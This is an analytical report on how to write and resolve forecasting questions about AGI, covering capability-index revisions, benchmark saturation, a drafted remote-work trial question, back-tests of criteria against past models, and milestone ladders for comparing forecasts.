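On 1 May 2025, the research organisation RAND opened the forecasting question *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score for OpenAI’s highest scoring* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025). It was to resolve to the latest score published as of 31 December. When the question opened, OpenAI's best model had a score of 70. The criteria excluded estimated scores but did not cover a change of index version.

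In comments that the RAND Forecasting Initiative published, one forecaster imagined DeepSeek and OpenAI scoring about 90, after which Artificial Analysis would make the tests harder and every score would drop to around 50. An earlier change had lowered the score of OpenAI's o1 from 90 to 62. Another forecaster dated that change to February 2025, doubted that there would be another so soon, and thought RAND should void the question if there was. RAND did void the question on OpenAI, along with a matching one on DeepSeek, *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score for DeepSeek’s highest scoring* (2025), without giving a reason on either page. Before that, forecasters had put a 38% chance on OpenAI scoring above 82. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below when version 4.0 of the index came out in January 2026.

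The scores have kept changing since then. The June scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the August score from Artificial Analysis (2026).

| Index version in 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1, June and July | 60 | 59 | – |
| 4.1.1, August | – | – | 63 |
| 4.3, September | 50 | 47 | 51 |

Scores can also change when the tests stay the same. Version 4.1.1 mainly replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers, and scores rose slightly. Revisions can raise scores as well as lower them. Astra scored 53 in version 4.3, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now lists it at 57.

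Metaculus asked what the highest score on this index would be on 31 August 2026, and the question drew 109 forecasters and 105 comments. Opus 5 had led with 63 on 6 August, and by luck, version 4.2 of the index came out four days after the question's date. Artificial Analysis said it had delayed updates to keep the index stable during major model launches. If it had released version 4.3 ten days earlier, the top score would have been about 53, and a forecaster who had judged AI progress perfectly could have missed by ten points. Even with the actual release dates, an administrator who checked the live page in mid-September would have found the wrong score, so the question writer needs to specify a dated copy of the page.

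A question writer could specify a version of the index in the criteria, but Artificial Analysis may stop running that version on new models, and outsiders cannot run it because some of its tests are private. Private tests, which carried 45% of the weight in version 4.3, make the index harder to game but also make the question dependent on one company. This is a small risk if the question closes within a few months, but the version will almost certainly change if the question stays open for a decade.

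Epoch's scores are steadier. Epoch AI wrote in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that its rough plan was to keep the two anchor scores as it added benchmarks, although its FAQ now says it may revisit them. Epoch also publishes its code, so anyone with the benchmark scores can recompute the index. But each new result can slightly change the estimates for older models. GPT-5 nano scores 138.8 in one of Epoch's data sets and 141.1 in another. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro 162.5 to 161.7 in Epoch's trend table, but trails it 161.0 to 161.3 in the table Epoch published with an analysis of how long each model led.

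These shifts are well within the margin of error, but that margin is itself a problem because questions about the frontier usually depend on the newest models, whose scores are the least certain. Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8. The interval for GPT-5.1, an older model close to the GPT-5 anchor, is only about a third as wide.

Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* has bands five points wide, and Fable 5's interval overlaps three of them. In April 2026, traders gave a 73% chance that the highest score would be at least 170. If the top score kept rising by 14 points a year from its March 2026 level, it would reach about 170 by the end of December, so traders expected progress to match or beat that trend.

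The market's rules cover revisions better than RAND's did. The market resolves to the most recent official score at the end of the year, even if Epoch has changed its method or its benchmarks. If the meaning of the scores changes, the judge, Eli Lifland, may convert them to the earlier scale or resolve the market as ambiguous. The market also has the same terms as the Remote Labor Index market on computing costs and on training on the test questions. These terms are harder to apply to an index, because to enforce them fully, Lifland would have to check dozens of benchmarks and then recompute the index.

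Questions on other indices will have the same difficulties. One part of Metaculus' question on top benchmark scores before September 2026 concerned the Vals Index and resolved at 81.9. That number is easy to look up, but a reader needs to know what the index contained at the time to interpret it.

### What a single number leaves out

The result of a strict bundle of tests depends on the AI's weakest ability, whereas an average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Under Artificial Analysis's weights, a system with perfect scores in three categories and zero in the fourth would get 75, far above any current model's score. Actual models are uneven too. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with category scores from 13.0 in science to 40.6 in knowledge work.

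Epoch's method also summarises each model's ability as a single number. This works well if models that are good at one benchmark tend to be good at the others. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. A question writer could require a minimum in each of the separate scores Epoch publishes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but none of those fields includes looking after a patient or negotiating a contract.

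An index can't measure an ability that none of its tests requires. Artificial Analysis's index is mostly text-based and in English, and the company tests speech and other languages separately. AA-Briefcase comes closest to a real job, with projects that span several weeks and include thousands of files. However, the AI completes each task in an independent run, without its own earlier work. For later weeks, it may instead get the same standard files as every other model. This makes the comparison fair, but an AI that forgot everything between tasks could still do well, even though an employee needs to remember earlier work.

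Epoch's index has different weaknesses. It needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out tests scored by Elo ratings, which often involve judgements of quality. Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more. An index of 41 benchmarks is harder to game than a single benchmark, but if developers train for all of them, adding more of the same kind won't help much.

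The most serious problem for an AGI question is that neither scale has a point that means "AGI". A threshold of 180 on Epoch's index, or 80 on Artificial Analysis's, would be a guess. Testing people wouldn't supply a good threshold either. Most adults would do badly on research-level physics and competition mathematics, so a typical person might score lower than models that few people would call AGI. The benchmarks are meant to separate AI systems from each other, and they omit many things that people find easy.

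### Scoring human abilities separately

Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, and colleagues tried to supply that missing point in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in its range of mental abilities and its skill in each. The definition is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and they test AI on ten of them. Each ability is worth 10% of an "AGI score", and a score of 100% means AGI.

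| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

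The total score more than doubled in under two and a half years, but the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. An index of exam-like tests would hardly show that gap, since exams don't require remembering earlier ones. Extrapolating the total would also be a mistake because progress was uneven. GPT-5 had already reached the maximum score in reading and mathematics, so further progress there couldn't raise the total.

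A question writer who used this score would need to choose the threshold carefully, because an AI that completely lacks one ability can still score 90%. A threshold of 90% would therefore allow an AGI with no long-term memory. A threshold of 95% would require at least half marks in every ability, and 100% would require full marks in all of them, which would make the question a strict bundle again. About 95% seems the best compromise, because it rules out a complete gap without letting one difficult subtest delay the result for years.

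*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, rates this approach highly for building on established tests and specifying which humans the AI has to match. It also notes that the definition leaves out autonomous agency and does not specify whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. An AI might answer every question well but never start or manage a project by itself. The review adds that the theory, though old, doesn't settle how to adapt human tests to machines or how much each ability should count, so the people who make those choices should disclose them. Equal weights are easy to understand, but the theory doesn't justify counting speed as much as reasoning.

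The criteria would also have to settle, before the question opens, whether notes stored outside the model count as long-term memory. A harness can save notes to a file and give them back to the model weeks later, much as the adapter did for Astra in ARC-AGI-3. If such notes count, an AI could gain several points without any change to the model, but excluding them would rule out a method that people also use when they keep a diary.

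Google DeepMind published its own cognitive framework for AGI in March 2026. Unlike a total score on Epoch's or Artificial Analysis's index, such frameworks give a question writer a list of abilities to require and a human standard for each. But every important model has to be newly tested against them, whereas Epoch and Artificial Analysis already publish index scores soon after a release. Anyone writing a question based on abilities therefore also has to name who will run the tests.

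## Writing a replacement question and testing it on past systems

A question writer has to make several decisions before publishing, including who will run the tests. It helps to decide first what the question is for, because a writer who starts with an appealing benchmark may end up fitting the purpose to it.

### A drafting procedure

These steps draw on forecasters' published advice and on what went wrong with earlier questions.

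1. **State the intent in one sentence**, and write a title that claims no more than the criteria do. A judge can then consult the intent when the wording fails, and the headline won't mislead readers. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a market about debt forgiveness on the exchange Kalshi. The relief went ahead, but the rules counted only relief by law or executive order. Traders had overlooked that detail, and many lost real money.
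2. **Choose the measure** by imagining a narrow system that would pass and a general one that would fail. The first guards against false resolution, the second against a question that stays open after AGI arrives. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of Racter, a simple program known for writing a book although it had none of the abilities an author normally needs.
3. **Fix the system, harness, number of attempts, cost limit and human comparison.** Otherwise two honest judges can reach different dates. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, cites a study in which the model GLM-5.1 went from 52.5% to 65.5% on 100 coding tasks after researchers changed its tools, context and feedback. A question with a 60% threshold would have had two answers for the same model.
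4. **Name who will run the test and who will pay for it**, so that the question doesn't wait for a demonstration that nobody has a reason to give, such as the Ferrari test.
5. **Name who decides, before anyone has a dispute to win.** Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet in 2016 on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, they needed an arbiter to work out what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant.
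6. **Freeze the versions of the test, the harness and the text**, so that a revised index can't change the result. *Guidelines*, the instructions for a dictionary of resolution conditions, borrows version numbers from software. A change from 1.0 to 1.1 would mark an addition that leaves existing forecasts valid, and 2.0 a change that makes them incompatible.
7. **Provide for the end of the test or its organiser**, as the weak AGI question did only by luck when the Loebner Prize ended. Metaculus assumes by default that a question is about the true answer and that a named source is only a way to find it. A writer who wants the source's own number, errors included, has to specify that.
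8. **Set a rule for ambiguity**, so that forecasters know how a judge will handle cases nobody foresaw. *Systematizing Epistemics* distinguishes writing the details in advance from stating principles and a procedure for settling details later. An AGI question needs both, since no writer in 2020 could have listed every dispute about harnesses.
9. **Set a review date**, when someone checks that the sources still exist and the text still fits the intent. The reviewer may open a successor but not edit the question. Without a review, a question can run until 2200 on tests nobody remembers.

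In its approval checklist, Metaculus advises against making resolution depend on a person using particular words, because people under pressure choose vague ones. This advice would rule out the developer's statement that can settle both the weak and strong AGI questions. Metaculus also prefers inflation-adjusted prices for questions running ten years or more, which matters for a cost limit, and discourages questions that depend on other questions.

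Metaculus recommends a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who saw the future could say definitively whether its criteria had been met. "Will AGI arrive by 2030?" fails because even someone who knew everything about 2030 wouldn't know what the writer meant by "AGI."

### A worked example

Suppose the intent is to find out when one AI system could first do most kinds of remote work as well as a competent professional, including work that it has to learn. The Remote Labor Index is a natural starting point because it covers many fields and organisations already run it. A first draft might read:

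> **When will an AI first do most remote freelance work as well as professionals?** This question resolves to the date the Center for AI Safety or Scale AI first publishes a score of at least 80% on the Remote Labor Index for one AI system. The system may use any harness but gets one attempt at each project. Its computing costs may not exceed the professionals' fees. Metaculus administrators decide disputes.

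This question is easy to judge, but it may resolve soon. The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) regrets not having appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A common way to allow for this is to extrapolate the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of the score p. If the log-odds keep rising at the same rate, the score will reach 80% around June 2027.

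The question could then resolve falsely in two ways. The first is **targeted training**. If the 240 projects stay the same, a developer could pay freelancers for thousands of similar ones and train a model on them. The model might then score 80% and still be useless in fields outside the index.

The second is **forgetting**. Every project in the index is separate, so an AI could score 80% even if it forgot every correction a client had made, which would soon get a person fired.

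The revision uses the index only to decide when a trial is worth holding, and makes the trial itself out of new work with feedback:

> **When will an AI system on public sale first pass a trial of unfamiliar remote work?** (Version 1.0) The intent is to find the date when one AI system could first do, and learn to do, most kinds of remote work as well as a competent professional. The question opens only once the platform has named an organiser with funds for the first trial and a council of five, with deputies. Council members may not forecast on the question or have a financial interest in an AI developer. The system must be a product any business can buy, with the same version, harness and settings throughout. It may use tools, notes and several models, but no human help except the client's feedback. A trial is due if the Center for AI Safety or Scale AI publishes a score of at least 60%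 for the system on the Remote Labor Index, or if four council members expect it to pass. The organiser holds at most one trial a year, announces it in advance and publishes every result. After the system goes on sale, the organiser draws 20 non-physical occupations at random from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics list and commissions two new assignments in each. Each assignment takes a professional about 30 hours, in five stages, with client feedback after each stage that later stages depend on. A professional with at least three years' experience also does each assignment. Three others review both results without knowing who or what produced them, and vote on whether a client should pay. If they reject the professional's work, the organiser replaces the assignment. The system gets one attempt and passes if reviewers accept its work on at least 32 of the 40 assignments and its computing,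 at list prices, costs at most five times the professionals' fees. The council rules by majority within 60 days of a trial, and developers' statements don't count. The question resolves to the day the successful version went on sale, and forecasts made after that day don't count. If the index ends or changes its method, only the council can call a trial. If the organiser closes, the council names another. If nobody holds a trial within a year of its becoming due, the council may count the system as passing only if all five members put its chance of success at 90% or more. Where the text is ambiguous, the council chooses the fair reading closest to the intent but may not waive a number. If it can't agree, the system has not passed. On January 1, 2029, and every two years after that, the council publishes a review, which may recommend a successor question but may not change this text. If no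 system on sale by December 31, 2045 has passed, the question resolves as "after 2045".

The threshold for holding a trial is 60% rather than 80% because an AI exactly as good as the professionals would lose about half the comparisons that weren't draws and might never reach 80%.

The pass mark for the trial allows for some bad luck. If reviewers accept 90% of a system's work on average and the assignments are independent, the system has a 98% chance of passing. The chance is 59% for a system at 80%, 11% at 70% and under 1% at 60%. Three trials of systems at 70% would give a 30% chance of at least one lucky pass, which is why trials are limited to one a year.

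At $60 an hour, the professionals would earn $72,000, and the reviewers would earn about $29,000 if they spent two hours on each result. A foundation could afford that, but the work would take far longer than the 15 minutes Metaculus normally allows its administrators.

The revised question still has weaknesses. If a company builds a general system and keeps it for its own research, the question will stay open until the system goes on sale. Reviewers may learn to recognise an AI's style. Some jobs, such as psychotherapy, are hard to turn into an assignment. The council's power to rule without a trial reintroduces opinion, though a single doubtful member can block such a ruling.

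### The back-test

A back-test applies criteria to past systems to see which would have met them. In this one, GPT-5, released in August 2025, represents the best systems of mid-2025. The Remote Labor Index result is instead for the best agent in October 2025. "Untested" means nobody ran the required test, sometimes because it didn't exist yet.

| Criterion | GPT-4 (2023) | Best of mid-2025 | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
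|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI question | Not met: Winograd score | Untested on the game | Depends on set-up: pausing, choice of judges |
| Strong AGI question | Not met: MMLU score | Untested | Untested |
| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| 85% on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games | Untested | Untested | Depends on set-up: harness |
| 80% time horizon of eight hours | Not met | Not met | Depends on set-up: tasks, fitted curve |
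| 40% on the Remote Labor Index | Untested | Not met | Not met |
| LEAP's definition, by panel vote | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| US employment down by a tenth | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 165 on Epoch's index | Not met | Not met | Met |
| 95% on Hendrycks's human abilities | Not met | Not met | Untested |
| Worked question, version 1.0 | Untested | Not met: no trial due | Not met: no trial due |

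Nobody ran the required test in 14 of the 33 cases, so finding someone to run it is at least as important as making it hard. All three results that depend on the set-up are for Astra, because the set-up only matters when a system is close to the threshold. A question writer should therefore back-test the newest system under several set-ups, since a back-test on GPT-4 alone would not have revealed the dispute about harnesses.

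The only "met" result shows how easily hindsight can affect a back-test. Astra scored 169 on Epoch's index, so a threshold of 170 would have changed the result to "not met".

A back-test that finds no problems is also weak evidence that the criteria are sound. Trying the weak AGI question's four tests on every system of 2019 would have revealed no problem, because nobody had yet built a chatbot that could do well in exams. Question writers should include some obviously unintelligent programs, such as ELIZA or the program that replays human moves in ARC-AGI-3, and revise the criteria if any of them passes.

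### Four standards for each kind of criterion

The next table rates each family of criteria on whether it avoids false resolution, would count a general system that arrived in an unexpected form, and resists targeted training, and on whether anyone will run and settle it. The ratings are judgements, and a reasonable person could rate several of the entries one step higher or lower.

| Family | Avoids false resolution | Counts unexpected forms | Resists training | Someone will settle it |
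|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bundle of tests | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Long adversarial Turing test | Good | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Hidden, unfamiliar tests | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Time horizon | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Paid projects | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |
| Panel vote on jobs | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
| Labour statistics | Poor | Fair | Good | Good |
| Capability index | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |

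The Turing test could miss an AGI that takes an unexpected form, because a generally intelligent system might refuse to pretend to be human. Labour statistics would eventually reflect any kind of AGI, but perhaps decades late.

Time horizons get a low rating for false resolution partly because a system could reach a horizon of months without being able to manage a month-long job that doesn't divide neatly. One participant in the discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argued that AI does well on very long software tasks mainly because they are easy to divide up and delegate.

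A panel vote has the best ratings because panelists can consider any evidence, but a panel can be wrong, and LEAP's is due to end in 2028. Paid projects are the best option that already has a published score. The worked question therefore combines a panel vote with paid projects.

### How long each measure lasted

| Measure | Published | Saturated, or latest position | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | Late 2024 | About 60 |
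| MMLU | September 2020 | September 2024 | 48 |
| FrontierMath, main set | November 2024 | 94% by September 2026 | 22 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 |
| GDPval | September 2025 | Level with experts, December 2025 | Under 3 |
| METR's expanded tasks | January 2026 | Nearly saturated, February 2026 | About 1 |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | March 2026 | September 2026 | 5 |
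| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | 81.2% | Over 8, still open |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | 41.3% | Over 13, still open |

GDPval is OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from a wide range of jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that hundreds of experts worked on it and that it probably cost millions of dollars. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon afterwards, yet AI's effects on the economy remained small. Evidently, AI can still pass an expensive, realistic test quickly, and passing it doesn't necessarily mean that AI can do the job.

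A test lasts longer if the first systems to take it do very badly, so the months measure more than its quality. METR's tasks were already close to the limit of what the best models could do when METR expanded them. Still, none of the saturated measures published since late 2024 lasted two years. A question meant to run for a decade should therefore require tasks written after the system's release.

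### Comparing medians of 2027, 2030 and 2050

The latest medians are September 2027 for the weak AGI question, April 2030 for the strong one and 2050 for LEAP's experts. These are forecasts of different events. LEAP's median is also conditional on its panel eventually agreeing that AGI exists, and without that condition it is about 2057.

The gap between the median forecasts for the two Metaculus questions probably comes mostly from their different definitions, because both draw on a large crowd from the same platform. But the gap has narrowed. In October 2025, the page for Anthony's weak AGI question showed medians of October 2027 and June 2033, 68 months apart. In a 2026 copy of the list from Metaculus, the medians were September 2027 and November 2030, 38 months apart. The faster people expect AI to improve, the fewer years they put between an easier milestone and a harder one, so adding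 a fixed number of years to convert between definitions would be a mistake.

The gap between the strong question and LEAP reflects differences in both the definition and the forecasters. A 2022 tournament gives some idea of how much the forecasters matter. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when a single system would pass nearly the same tests as the strong question, with Montezuma's Revenge in place of the Ferrari. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports medians of 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. Metaculus forecasters gave 2040 for the strong question at the time, six years earlier than the experts and 20 years earlier than the superforecasters on similar wording.

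If the same differences held today, they would imply these dates for the strong question:

| Group | Same difference in years | Same difference in proportion | LEAP's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2036 | 2031 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 2034 | 2047 |

The second column adds the six or 20 years to 2030. The third assumes that, as in 2022, experts expect the wait to be about a third longer than Metaculus forecasters do, and superforecasters about twice as long. For experts, the definition would explain 14 to 19 of the 20 years between 2030 and 2050. For superforecasters, it might explain 13 years or none. These figures are rough because the tournament's panels were small and had different members from LEAP's, and the tournament closed a month before ChatGPT's release.

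Changing the definition can greatly change the same people's forecasts. The superforecasters in the tournament gave a 50% chance that AI would pass the four tests by 2060. But in a follow-up survey, Hadshar reports, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be a cheap, complete substitute for human labour or would transform the world as profoundly as such a substitute would. More superforecasters answered the follow-up than the original question, and it offered no reward for accuracy, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain fully.

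*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) suggests that people who do well on short-term questions, such as superforecasters, learn to expect slow change, which is a good rule for forecasting next month's news but may be a bad one for the next 20 years.

### Running old and new questions together

Platforms can separate the effect of who is forecasting from the effect of the definition. LEAP could ask its panel the strong AGI question, and Metaculus could open a question with LEAP's definition. If LEAP's experts gave 2040 for the strong question, half of the 20-year gap would come from the forecasters and half from the definition. For the same reason, a platform should keep an old question open alongside its successor for at least a year. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a jump in the forecast comes from the new wording or from news about AI.

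An expert could also answer a conditional question: if a system meets the strong question's criteria in April 2030, when will LEAP's panel agree that AGI exists? An answer of 2032 would mean the expert sees the two definitions as close, so their original forecast of 2050 must reflect doubt that AI will pass the strong question's tests by 2030. If they answered 2048 instead, they would see the definitions as very different.

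Conditional questions can also show whether a criterion is worth using. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI in LEAP's sense a 30% chance by 2035 if the strong question has resolved "yes" by 2030, and 5% if it hasn't. A "yes" would then be real evidence, but if the chances were 18% and 17%, it would barely change the forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this idea to look for informative questions about AI risk, drawing 75 questions from interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters.

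AI forecasters could make such comparisons easy. Alexander reports that they now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. The same AI can answer the weak, strong and LEAP wordings in separate sessions, which keeps the forecaster constant. It can also work through hundreds of combinations of assumptions, which no person would have the patience to do.

But these questions are less traditional in two respects. First, they are conditional, and when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year ago, it did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought it was still behind top superforecasters. Second, they are about AI progress, which both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem,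 one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. In September, OpenAI announced an AI-produced solution to one of them. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey that Todd cites had not expected anything like it until about 2054. An AI may estimate the gap between the dates for two definitions more accurately than it estimates either date, but apparently nobody has tested this.

### Shared definitions and ladders of milestones

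In *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, charted how 15 forecasts, mostly from individual researchers, had moved since 2023. It tried to put them on one scale by using a shared definition, that AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch admits that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasts, and the chart includes Metaculus, whose questions rely on specific tests.

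The chart is therefore more reliable for how forecasts changed than for the dates themselves. If a forecaster keeps the same private definition, it affects both the old and new forecasts, so the direction of the change is still informative. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier.

The last of the nine forecasts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The report grades its forecasts every year, and numeric thresholds make that easier. An earlier forecast predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from AI agents while spending on agent advertising reached $5 billion. Agents did start buying things, but the report could still grade the forecast a miss because it found no evidence that they had reached either threshold. "AGI 2027" gives a grader no comparable threshold to check.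 Even its deadline is unclear, because if the next report comes out in October, as this year's did, 2027 will have almost three months left.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, judges it the only one of the nine that nobody can grade, but partly defends it. There is no agreed definition of AGI, and the choice of definition largely determines the date, so leaving the definition blank may be honest. Giving a date for each of several definitions would be more useful, though.

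Ajeya Cotra makes the case for doing that in Planned Obsolescence, arguing that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Cotra proposes a ladder of three milestones, defined by what would happen if people or AI systems stopped work in some part of the economy:

- **Adequacy:** without people, AI could keep making at least some progress, however slowly.
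- **Parity:** losing the AI systems would slow work down more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** work would go faster without people.

Applying adequacy, parity and supremacy to both AI research and AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants, gives six dates to forecast instead of one. Cotra expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and would not be totally shocked if it had already arrived. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy less than a year after that.

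In an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a more vivid milestone for AI takeover risk, a population of AI systems that could sustain itself and grow even if every human died. In January 2026, Cotra thought this would more likely than not happen within ten years. The definition is useful because it makes disagreements easier to see than the term "AGI" does, since someone who believes AGI is already here may find that forecast absurd. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* brought Cotra together with the journalist Timothy B. Lee after the two had argued about the date.

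The steps of a ladder can also be defined by how much time human experts get for a task. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* cites the researcher Richard Ngo, who calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts are given time t for each task. A platform could ask when one-hour, one-day and one-month AGI will arrive, and learn more from the gaps between the forecast dates than from any single date.

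Cotra's milestones are harder to turn into forecasting questions. No company will remove its researchers to test whether AI can barely manage without them, so AI will probably reach adequacy in AI research without anyone noticing, as Cotra acknowledges. A forecasting platform would need a smaller experiment that someone might run. One possibility comes from another forecast in the State of AI Report, which predicts that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research with equal time and computing. Lee rates that forecast as hard to grade because nobody has specified who decides what counts as winning.
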